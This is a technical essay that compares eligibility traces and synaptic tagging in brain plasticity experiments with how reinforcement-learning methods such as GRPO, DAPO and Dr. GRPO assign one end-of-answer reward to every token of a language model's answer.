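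The one-minute delay means little here because the dopamine stayed in the bath for at least ten minutes. Gerstner and colleagues point out that this is not a brief burst, and suggest that the process may be closer to memory consolidation than to learning actions. Brzosko and colleagues argue that a one-second window can't explain how animals learn from rewards that come much later.

Their result also creates a problem for Izhikevich's cancellation of chance pairings, because dopamine made both firing orders strengthen the synapse in these slices. When the cell fired only 10 milliseconds before the input, the slice's own dopamine was enough to strengthen the synapse to 202 per cent of baseline. When Brzosko and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors, the same pairing weakened it to 72 per cent. If dopamine acts this way in a living hippocampus, some other process would have to correct for chance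 pairings.

### A third factor inside one cell

Plasticity in hippocampal cells can also have a window of seconds, without added dopamine. Many of these cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. Bittner and colleagues (2017) found that in a running mouse, a single plateau potential, a large and prolonged rise in the cell's voltage, could make a place cell fire reliably at a new place from then on.

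In the matching slice experiment described by Gerstner and colleagues, the experimenters stimulated inputs to a cell with ten pulses, which raised its voltage by about 10 millivolts but didn't make it fire. They then injected current for 300 milliseconds to produce a plateau potential. The synapses strengthened even if the input had stopped one or two seconds before the plateau, and also if the plateau began before the input. After only five pairings, the potentiation was around 200 per cent. An animal running at normal speed covers about 50 centimetres of track in a window of several seconds, so the cell can come to fire before the animal reaches the place where the plateau occurred.

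Bittner and colleagues regard this as non-Hebbian, because the input comes too early to have helped cause the plateau. In their model, an incoming spike is enough to make a synapse eligible. Gerstner and colleagues argue that the input also raised the voltage of the receiving cell, which can serve as the second factor, and that the plateau is the third. As a test, they predict that input at a single synapse that raises the voltage by less than 2 millivolts should leave no trace, and a plateau one second later should not strengthen the synapse.

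The plateau occurs in one cell, whereas a dopamine burst reaches many. A signal confined to one cell can help solve the structural part of the credit problem, because synapses on other cells don't change even if they carry traces. But something still has to determine which cell has the plateau. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that surprising events may make many cells ready to produce one, and that only those with strong enough input at the time do so.

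### Intact animals

Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, tested the idea in anaesthetised rats. They recorded from single striatal cells, stimulated the motor cortex to provide the input, and injected current to make the cell fire. They paired the input and the firing 60 times, once every ten seconds. Pairing alone slightly weakened the synapses when the input came first, and caused no significant change when the cell fired first.

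In another group, a light flashed in the rat's eye one second after each pairing, followed one second later by electrical stimulation of the midbrain region that supplies the striatum with dopamine. Rats will work for this stimulation, so the flash should have come to predict a reward. The order of firing now mattered. Synapses weakened when the cell had fired first and strengthened when the input had come first, ending about 20 percentage points above those that had received pairing alone. Dopamine thus seems to preserve the effect of firing order in the striatum, although it abolished that effect in the hippocampal slices, so Izhikevich's cancellation could still work in the striatum.

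The synapses did not strengthen when Fisher and colleagues then left out the flash but kept the midbrain stimulation two seconds after pairing. They conclude that a reward-related signal two seconds late can no longer act on the trace. They describe their results as the first evidence in an intact animal for an eligibility trace with natural reinforcement signals.

When Fisher and colleagues removed the flash, they changed the kind of signal as well as its delay, which weakens the conclusion about timing. In the group where the synapses strengthened, the flash had begun to excite the recorded cells, probably through the thalamus. They acknowledge that midbrain stimulation alone might also have failed to strengthen synapses at a one-second delay, because it might not have excited the cells enough. They tested the flash and stimulation together with an extra delay only in simulation, not in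 rats. They also didn't measure dopamine release after the flash. Blocking D1 receptors alone prevented strengthening in only some cells, while blocking both D1 and adenosine A2A receptors prevented it robustly.

They also say Yagishita's effect is absent at a two-second delay, although Yagishita and colleagues include two seconds in their window. The disagreement is about the edge of the window, where the effect is small and easy to miss.

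Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, tested whether a similar window appears in awake animals. They held each mouse's head in place, played a half-second tone and put a drop of water directly into its mouth. Mice that learned the association licked in response to the tone alone. They learned it when the water came up to one second after the tone began, but not when it came before the tone or two seconds after the tone began. Learning required CaMKII and D1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Blocking CaMKII in the prefrontal cortex made no difference.

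The signal from a tone passes through several brain regions before it reaches the accumbens, and the delay could have arisen in one of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore replaced the tone with weak light stimulation of the fibres that connect the amygdala, a region that carries information about cues, to the accumbens. They found the same window. Mice that had failed to learn with a two-second delay learned the next day with a one-second delay, so the stimulation was working.

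The match with the slice experiments is close, but it is based on licking, not on measurements of synapses. The two-second groups were also smaller than the one-second groups, with 7 mice against 11 in the tone experiment and 5 against 10 in the light experiment, so a weak effect at two seconds would be harder to detect. Animals in other tasks can learn with delays of up to a minute, so a one-second trace in the accumbens can't be the only way brains connect an event with a later reward.

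### Synaptic tags

A lasting increase in synaptic strength needs new proteins, which a neuron makes mostly in its cell body and which can then travel to many synapses. Yet only the synapses that took part in the original activity stay stronger. To explain this, Frey and Morris (1997) proposed that the activity leaves a tag at these synapses, and that the tag captures the proteins as they pass. This is called synaptic tagging and capture.

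Frey and Morris tested it in slices of rat hippocampus, with two electrodes that stimulated separate sets of synapses on the same cells. Strong, repeated stimulation strengthens synapses for many hours, provided that the cells can make proteins. Weak stimulation normally strengthens them for less than three hours. But when Frey and Morris stimulated one set strongly and then the other weakly, the second set also stayed strong for many hours.

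They proposed that the strong stimulation made the cells produce proteins, and that the weak stimulation set a tag that captured some of them. On this account, the lasting change in the second pathway needed both the proteins and a tag to mark its synapses. In another version of the experiment, they stimulated the second pathway strongly while a drug blocked protein synthesis. Its synapses stayed strong too, because the cells had already made the proteins in response to the first pathway.

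The tag disappeared within three hours. Gerstner and colleagues put its decay time at about one hour. They treat tagging as a three-factor process in which joint activity sets the tag and a further signal triggers protein synthesis. Dopamine is the best-known candidate for that signal.

Moncada and Viola (2007) found the same pattern in behaviour. Rats that received a weak foot shock when they stepped off a platform avoided stepping down again for a short time, but had forgotten by the next day. Rats that also explored an unfamiliar arena within about an hour of the training still remembered a day later, while exploring a familiar arena did not help. The effect depended on dopamine D1/D5 receptors and on new proteins in the hippocampus. In their account, which they called behavioural tagging, the weak training sets the tag and the new surroundings cause the cells to make the proteins. They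 did not observe a tag at a synapse, but the timing and the drug effects match those in brain slices.

A synaptic tag and an eligibility trace are both temporary marks that a later signal can act on. A synapse with an eligibility trace has not changed yet and will change only if a third factor arrives. A tagged synapse has usually changed already, within minutes of the activity, but drifts back as the tag fades unless new proteins arrive. Those proteins can come before the tag, as in the two-pathway experiment. For eligibility traces, however, He and colleagues found that a neuromodulator released before pairing had no effect.

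In the lever example, an eligibility trace of one or two seconds helps determine whether the water strengthens the synapse that drove the mouse's push. If the mouse is moved to a new cage half an hour later, a tag could help that change last until the next day. But the move could equally preserve any other change from the same hour, including one at a synapse that turned the mouse's head.

### The windows side by side

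The experiments measure delay from different starting points, so their figures can't go straight into one ranking:

| Experiment | Preparation | Later signal | Delay counted from | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagishita and colleagues | Mouse striatum, slice | Dopamine, 0.3 s | Start of 1 s of pairing | 0.3 to 2 s | −1 s, 5 s |
| He and colleagues, strengthening | Cortex, slice | Noradrenaline, 10 s | End of pairing | 0 s; about half the effect at 5 s | 10 s |
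| He and colleagues, weakening | Cortex, slice | Serotonin, 10 s | End of pairing | 0 s, 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Brzosko and colleagues | Mouse hippocampus, slice | Dopamine, 10 to 12 min | End of about 8 min of pairing | Within 1 min; partial at 10 min | 30 min |
| Bittner and colleagues | Mouse hippocampus, slice | Plateau potential, 0.3 s | End of input | 1 to 2 s | – |
| Fisher and colleagues | Striatum of anaesthetised rats | Flash, then midbrain stimulation | Each pairing | Flash at 1 s, stimulation at 2 s | Stimulation alone at 2 s |
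| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Awake mice (licking) | Water | Start of tone | 0 to 1 s | 2 s |
| Frey and Morris (tag) | Rat hippocampus, slice | New proteins | Activity that set the tag | About 1 h | 3 h |

Most of the synaptic experiments tested only a few delays, so they give a rough upper limit on how long each trace lasts but little information about how it fades. The time constants used in simulations, including Izhikevich's 1 second, are therefore reasonable guesses rather than measured values.

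The pairings were also far more regular than those an animal would normally experience. Yagishita and colleagues used 150 at each spine, and He and colleagues used 200 in the experiments that established how long the traces last. Some of this repetition was needed to produce a measurable change, but a thirsty mouse may get only a handful of rewarded pushes. Bittner's five pairings are closest to that number, though each required a plateau potential.

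Slices add further uncertainty because they cut off much of a cell's normal input, and experimenters often choose the neuromodulator's concentration themselves. Fisher and colleagues kept the brain whole but had to anaesthetise the rats, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used awake mice but measured only their licking. None of these experiments varied the delay of a reward in an awake animal while also measuring the strength of the synapse expected to change.

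## How does one reward at the end reach every token of an answer?

A synapse needs a mark that outlasts the delay before a reward, but a computer training a language model can store the whole answer and work out each token's score afterwards. The training procedure then multiplies every token's score by the same number, which is based on the reward. This rule, called uniform outcome credit, follows from the mathematics of raising an average reward, together with two simplifying choices.

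### From the average reward to single tokens

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, $R(y)$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

The reward of a given answer doesn't depend on the weights. When the weights change, only the probabilities change, so the gradient is

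$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. Sampling a few answers doesn't help yet either, because the terms are not weighted by how often the model produces each answer. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, credit the solution to Williams. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

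$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big], \qquad s_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. A trainer can sample some answers, multiply each answer's summed scores by its reward, and average the results. This is REINFORCE with a single reward at the end. Because $R(y)$ is outside the sum, it multiplies every score in the answer. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens contributes 2,000 scores, each with a weight of 1.

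### Two conditions for equal credit

Trainers usually refine this estimate to make it less noisy, and either of the usual refinements could give different tokens different credit. One refinement takes account of when rewards arrive. A token can't influence a reward that came before it, so the method multiplies its score only by the rewards that follow, known as the return:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

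If the only reward, $R$, comes after the last token and the discount $\gamma$ is 1, the return is $R$ at every position. With a discount of 0.999, the first token of a 2,000-token answer would receive only about 14 per cent of the reward. Shen and colleagues explain that language models can do without discounting because it serves to keep the total reward finite in tasks that may never end, and an answer always ends.

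The other refinement is the baseline. In the derivation by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the baseline may depend on the prompt and on all the tokens written so far, but not on the token whose score it multiplies. As with Williams's baselines, the average update stays the same, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and the average score is therefore zero:

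$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla \log \pi(v) = \sum_v \nabla \pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline usually recommended in theory is the reward expected from the partial answer, which gives different tokens different credit. In the earlier example, a substitution raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7. If the final answer is correct, the token that completes the substitution gets 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, and the token after it gets 1 − 0.7 = +0.3. If the baseline is instead the chance of success given only the prompt, say 0.25, every token in the answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, including the filler.

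Uniform credit therefore needs both an undiscounted reward at the end and a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, attribute it to the first condition. But their derivation replaces the value of the partial answer with the value of the prompt without justification, and this substitution removes the differences between tokens. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) can train on the same final score with a critic, which generally gives tokens different advantages.

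Some tasks also give rewards along the way, for instance when a model uses a tool several times. Giving every token the total reward then credits later tokens with rewards the model had already earned. Those earlier rewards are fixed when the model chooses a token, so they cancel on average, as a baseline does. They make the update noisier without changing its average direction, although Mishra and colleagues call the effect a bias that grows with each turn.

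### One group of eight answers

The prompt-only baseline still has to come from somewhere. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a group of answers to the same prompt. It takes the group's mean reward as the baseline and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

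Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64 answers per question.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to one problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so before the division each token in a correct answer gets +0.75 and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.25. The advantages of the eight answers add up to zero, since 2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.43, so the division turns the two values into +1.73 and −0.58. Other groups of eight give different numbers:

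| Correct answers | Credit if correct, before dividing | Credit if wrong, before dividing | Credit if correct, after dividing | Credit if wrong, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Strictly, the mean breaks the rule for baselines because it includes the reward of the answer being judged, but this changes only the scale of the update, as Liu and colleagues note. Comparing each answer only with the other seven gives a correct one 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These are the earlier values multiplied by 8/7.

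When every answer in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. This happens when a problem is too easy or too hard. If the model solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by generating extra groups and keeping only those with both correct and wrong answers. Adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 42 to 50 per cent. The step was the last of several changes added in sequence, so the gain might have been different in another order.

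Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers, the division doubles the credit when four are correct but triples it when one or seven are, so very hard and very easy problems get more weight than the policy gradient would give them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that these problems receive larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer outcome. When one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but the average absolute advantage across the group is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

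### Equal credit, unequal changes

Giving every token the same advantage does not change every token's probability by the same amount, partly because the score depends on how probable the token was. The network's last layer produces a number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities. If the chosen token had probability $p$, its score with respect to its own number is $1 - p$, which has the same form as Williams's eligibility for a unit that fires.

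A token with probability 0.99 therefore has a score of 0.01, and one with probability 0.2 has a score of 0.8. With an advantage of +0.75, the pushes are 0.0075 and 0.6, so the unlikely token gets 80 times as much. The predictable end of a stock phrase hardly changes, however good or bad the answer was. But a surprising word in a correct answer gets a large push even if it is irrelevant. The effect on weights deeper in the network also depends on how those weights influence these final numbers.

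Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty also varies from token to token. *DAPO* and Liu and colleagues leave it out.

### Long and short answers

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers, so each token's credit is divided by the length of its answer. In the group of eight, before division by the standard deviation, a token in a correct answer gets 0.75/500 = 0.0015 if the answer has 500 tokens, and a quarter of that if it has 2,000. A token in a wrong answer gets −0.0005 at 500 tokens and −0.000125 at 2,000. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

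Liu and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, had grown longer throughout training. Many people had taken the growth as a sign of better reasoning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights once with ordinary GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a version that drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Answers grew longer under both at first. Under GRPO they kept growing even as reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems.

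So the division by length explains only some of the growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that, with a simpler training method, models trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations, and all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not.

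*DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so that every token in the group has the same weight. Dr. GRPO can divide by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. Suppose a group consists of one answer of 500 tokens and another of 2,000, and the constant is 4,000:

| Method | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Share of total weight, short and long |
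|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 50% and 50% |
| DAPO | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 20% and 80% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 20% and 80% |

No method can give equal weight to every token and also to every answer. As *HISPO* (2026) notes, DAPO's rule gives longer answers more total weight. Dr. GRPO does the same, but its constant also keeps a token's weight equal across groups, whereas under DAPO's formula a token counts for less if the group's answers are long. Dr. GRPO is therefore the closest of the three to the original policy gradient.

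The effect on accuracy seems small. When the DAPO team switched to equal token weights, the AIME score rose only from 41 to 42 per cent, though they found training more stable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also links the original weighting to instability. Training was unstable for a model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, and its wrong answers tended to be much longer than its correct ones. A second model, whose answers varied less in length, trained stably. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

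### Tokens that stop counting

Generating answers is expensive, so trainers often make several updates with one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. They then limit the change by using, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

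where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token in a good answer contributes no further gradient once it has become more than 20 per cent more likely. A token in a bad answer stops contributing once it has become more than 20 per cent less likely. The advantage is still the same for every token, but some tokens no longer respond to it.

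The upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. In an example from *DAPO*, the limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the token is never clipped from above. In *DAPO*'s own training, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The DAPO team raised the limit to 1.28 times the old probability, and the AIME score went from 36 to 38 per cent. Clipping can also steer training when the rewards are random.

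Clipping matters more when a recipe reuses its data more often. The DAPO experiments made 16 updates per batch. *DeepSeekMath* made one, so the ratio was 1 when it computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect.

### Answers that begin the same way

Answers to the same prompt often share their opening words. Suppose one correct answer and three wrong ones in the group of eight begin with the same ten tokens. Each of these tokens has the same score in all four answers, because everything before it is identical. With equal token weights and no division by the standard deviation, its total credit is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. If both correct answers and two wrong ones began this way, the total would be 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1. A shared opening gets credit in proportion to how much the average reward of the answers that use it exceeds the group's average.

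In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that GRPO with equal token weights and a single update per batch gives exactly the same update as a method that scores each shared stretch of text by the average reward of the answers that contain it. A process reward model scores the steps of an answer rather than only its result.

To see how often this happens, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. Some overlap of this kind appeared in 99.8 per cent of groups of six answers and in all groups of 36. These figures overstate the effect's importance, because a group counts even if two of its answers share only their first token. The overlap grew during training as the answers became more alike. But once an answer diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens all get the same advantage. If that happens at token 20 and the decisive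 step comes at token 900, the shared opening doesn't help identify that step.

A shared opening can also lose credit even when the best answer begins with it. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, six answers have an average reward of 0.42. Three of them share an opening, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. The opening gets an advantage of −0.22, and the update applies it once for each of the three answers.

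They regard this as a flaw and propose dividing each token's credit by the number of answers that share it. In a small test, a model had to choose left or right four times. One path earned 1, every other path with the same first step earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. Under GRPO, models found the best path early but had abandoned it by the end of training in all five runs. With the correction, they took it about 75 per cent of the time.

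But the negative credit is accurate as long as the model usually continues the opening badly, because using that opening then lowers the average reward. The exact policy gradient would also make the opening less likely. The correction trades some accuracy in the gradient for a better chance of keeping a promising start. On mathematics benchmarks, the correction did better than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, but these came from only four pairs of training runs, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

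### How common is the rule?

Uniform outcome credit is common in published research on training models to reason. He, Wu and Wang (2026) describe it in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* as the approach of GRPO and its recent variants. Shen and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B among the reasoning models trained in this style. Sullivan and Koller say the version with equal token weights is standard in widely used training software.

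*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) applies the rule outside mathematics, to a model that interprets short video dramas, with one shared advantage for each answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also builds on DAPO.

Some training recipes depart from uniform credit. *DeepSeekMath* itself included a variant that scores each reasoning step and gives a token the sum of the scores that follow. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. They gave the planning and the code separate advantages, though all tokens within each part still shared the same advantage.

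The DAPO team complained in 2025 that the developers of leading reasoning models withheld key training details, so the rule may be more or less common in the models most people use than in research papers.

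## How do the two rules correspond, term by term?

A fading eligibility trace and uniform outcome credit are two settings of the same formula. Suppose a learner keeps one running total, $z$, for each weight. At every step it multiplies the old total by a decay factor $\beta$ and adds the newest score:

$$z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + s_t, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

When a reward $R$ arrives after the last step, $T$, the weight changes by

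$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(R-b)\,z_T = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^{\,T-t}s_t$$

With $\beta = 1$, no score decays, so the rule multiplies every score by the same $R - b$, which is uniform outcome credit. With $\beta$ below 1, the total is a decaying trace, and a score from $k$ steps before the last is scaled by $\beta^k$.

Suppose the three tokens of an answer have scores of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 for one weight. With $\beta = 1$, nothing fades, and the running total goes from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trace halves at each step before the next score is added, and the total goes from 0.4 to 0.1 to 0.25. If the answer earns 0.5 more than expected and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.025 in the first case and by 0.0125 in the second. The first token contributes 0.4 of the final 0.5 in the first case, but only 0.1 of the final 0.25 in the second.

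The decay factor $\beta$ and the time constant $\tau$ of a synaptic trace both describe how quickly the trace fades. If each step lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, then $\beta = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$, so a trace with a time constant of 1 s keeps about 90 per cent of its size over a step of 0.1 s.

Storing the whole answer and multiplying the scores afterwards gives the same sum. The match is exact only for the plain policy gradient, without clipping or division by answer length.

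### Where the formula comes from

Williams's 1992 paper includes the version with $\beta = 1$. He noted that a network could compute it while running, with one accumulator per weight, because the eligibilities don't depend on the eventual reward. He also reported that this version learned especially slowly in simulations, which didn't surprise him because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

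In *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (1998), Kimura and Kobayashi studied traces of this kind in a learner that also has a critic. Their 2000 journal article, *An Analysis of Actor-Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, describes the method as an extension of REINFORCE to tasks that never end.

Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, analysed what is lost when the trace fades. They too considered tasks that never end, in which a reward can come at any step and the aim is to raise the average reward per step. Their method, GPOMDP, multiplies each reward by the current trace and averages the products over time. Williams's method empties the trace at the end of each episode, but a never-ending task may have no episode boundaries, or none that the learner can recognise. Fading keeps the trace from growing without limit.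 A learner could instead keep only the last $n$ scores, but it would then have to store $n$ numbers for every weight, while GPOMDP stores only the trace and the running average.

### What fading does to the estimate

A fading trace gives a biased estimate because it gives too little credit for rewards that come long after an action. The trace covers roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is 100 for a $\beta$ of 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Baxter and Bartlett prove that the bias disappears as $\beta$ approaches 1. They also show that the estimate points in nearly the right direction if $1/(1-\beta)$ is large compared with the task's mixing time, which is how long it takes for the current situation to stop depending on where the process started.

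A longer trace makes the estimate noisier. Baxter and Bartlett state that the variance grows roughly with $1/(1-\beta)$, but leave the analysis to another paper. Raising $\beta$ from 0.99 to 0.999 would then make the variance about ten times as large. A learner in such a task therefore does best with a trace just long enough to cover most of the delays that matter.

Their results don't carry over directly to a language model's answer. An answer ends, so $\beta = 1$ gives an unbiased estimate with finite variance, and the only reason to fade credit is to reduce noise. Fading also does more harm when there is only one reward. If rewards come at every step, a trace that covers 100 steps still links each action to the rewards soon after it, but in a 2,000-token answer with one reward at the end, it gives almost no credit to the first 1,500 tokens.

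Fading also changes the learning objective when answers differ in length. With a $\beta$ of 0.99, a token gets 2.7 times as much credit if the correct answer ends 100 tokens sooner, and 2.7 times as much blame if a wrong answer does. The rule therefore favours tokens that lead quickly to correct answers and slowly to wrong ones. GRPO's division by answer length has a similar effect.

### Coincidences and scores

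A synaptic trace in a three-factor rule usually records a coincidence, whereas the running total above records scores. The simplest Hebbian version records each event as $xy$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is 1 if the cell fires and 0 if it doesn't. Williams's eligibility, $(y-p)\,x$, also subtracts the probability $p$ that the cell would fire. In the earlier example, where $x$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.3, this eligibility was +0.7 for a spike and −0.3 for silence. The Hebbian values would be 1 and 0.

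The subtraction matters if the baseline is wrong. Suppose the mouse gets water on every trial whatever this cell does, but the mouse's expectation is stuck at 0.5, so the reward signal is always +0.5. The Hebbian synapse gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per trial on average, before multiplying by the learning rate, even though its cell had no effect on the reward. The score-based synapse gains nothing on average, because its positive and negative eligibilities cancel.

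The two rules produce the same average weight change when the baseline is accurate. If water comes only when the cell fires, the expected reward is 0.3, and the reward signal is +0.7 after a spike and −0.3 after silence. The Hebbian synapse gains 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The score-based synapse gains 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.21. A Hebbian trace can follow the reward gradient in this simple case, but only if the third factor subtracts the reward expected in the animal's current situation, so one running average across easy and hard tasks would not be enough.

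In some models of spiking cells, the score resembles a Hebbian trace. *Learning in neural networks by reinforcement of irregular spiking* (Xie and Seung, 2004) builds on the observation that real neurons fire irregularly. If a cell's firing is partly random, it has some probability of firing at each moment, so its spikes have a score just as tokens do. In a typical model of such a cell, a synapse's score rises when the cell fires soon after an input on that synapse, which resembles the strengthening half of STDP. The score falls a little at each moment when the input makes a spike likely but the cell doesn't fire. Standard STDP has no such term, and its weakening depends on the order of firing.

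In *Reinforcement learning through modulation of spike-timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, Florian (2007) derived rules for spiking cells from a reinforcement-learning algorithm and then tested two simpler ones. The first was ordinary STDP multiplied by the reward. The second added a decaying trace at each synapse, so it could also learn from delayed rewards. Both could learn XOR, a task in which the network must respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. So an approximate score can be good enough, at least for a network and task this small.

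The slice experiments with paired spikes do not show which kind of record a real synapse keeps, because the experimenters forced the cell to fire. Distinguishing the two would require testing whether a synapse acquires a negative trace when its cell was likely to fire but stayed silent.

### How does each weight get its own share?

A reward signal that reaches every synapse equally leaves the structural question open, but some third factors are more selective. Gerstner and colleagues sort three-factor rules by how specific the third factor is:

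- A global factor is the same everywhere, as in Izhikevich's network: $dw_{ij}/dt = e_{ij}\,M(t)$, where $j$ is the presynaptic cell and $i$ the postsynaptic one.
- A neuron-specific factor starts from the same broadcast, but each cell responds to it in its own way: $dw_{ij}/dt = e_{ij}\,h_i(M(t))$. The function $h_i$ is zero for a cell that the neuromodulator doesn't reach.
- An error-specific factor gives each cell a separate error signal: $dw_{ij}/dt = e_{ij}\,M_i(t)$.

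Striatal cells with D1 receptors and those with D2 receptors respond to dopamine in opposite directions, so they fit the second pattern. The third pattern includes backpropagation, the standard method for computing how a small change in each of a network's weights would affect its output. In backpropagation, a cell's error is a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer, which requires finely tuned connections running backwards from the output.

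Uniform outcome credit resembles the global rules in that every token and every weight receives the same advantage, but that advantage multiplies a score that backpropagation has computed separately for each weight. In a language model, the information that distinguishes one weight from another is therefore in the record of past activity, so the reward signal can be crude.

In Williams's basic networks, every unit fires at random and learns from the correlation between its own variations and the reward, without using information about its connections to other units. He also considered networks in which only the output is random and the inner units are deterministic. Backpropagation can compute the eligibility of every weight in such a network. A language model that samples its next token is a network of this kind.

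The basic version has a harder problem because each synapse must detect its own cell's effect on reward against the noise from all the other cells. If a reward depended equally on 1,000 cells that fired randomly and independently, each cell would account for a thousandth of the variation in reward. With exact scores for the whole network, the remaining noise comes from the choice of tokens, since the inner units add none.

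Brains may have ways to narrow the search without full backpropagation. *Learning with three factors* (Kuśmierz, Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2017) reviews several. In one model, a group of cells chooses by majority, and if the choice is punished, learning is more efficient when the minority that favoured the other option receives a reward signal. In another, feedback from the output marks the cells that took part in the chosen action, and only their synapses can change. This feedback is a fourth factor, alongside the reward and the activity of the two cells that a synapse connects. Kuśmierz and colleagues also write that no known biological mechanism could support the coordinated error signals that standard backpropagation needs, although they discuss several circuits that might approximate it.

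Eligibility traces can do part of this work. Bellec and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proposed a method called e-prop for networks whose cells feed back onto one another. They showed that the gradient of the network's error $E$ splits into two factors at each moment:

$$\frac{dE}{dw_{ij}} = \sum_t L_i(t)\,e_{ij}(t)$$

The trace $e_{ij}$ records how past inputs through the synapse still affect the state of the receiving cell, and the synapse can update it over time from local information. The learning signal $L_i$ measures how much the cell's firing at that moment affects the error. This equation is exact if $L_i$ includes every later effect of the spike, including those that pass through other cells, but a network can't compute these effects in advance. E-prop keeps only the direct effect on the output, which reaches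 the cell through fixed feedback connections that can even be random.

E-prop is a three-factor rule with a cell-specific third factor, and it approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute. In simulations, it performed nearly as well as full backpropagation on a speech-recognition task, and a reward-based version learned to play simple Atari games. Its trace depends on the receiving cell's internal state as well as on Hebbian coincidence. In cells that adapt slowly to their own firing, this state can carry information for seconds.

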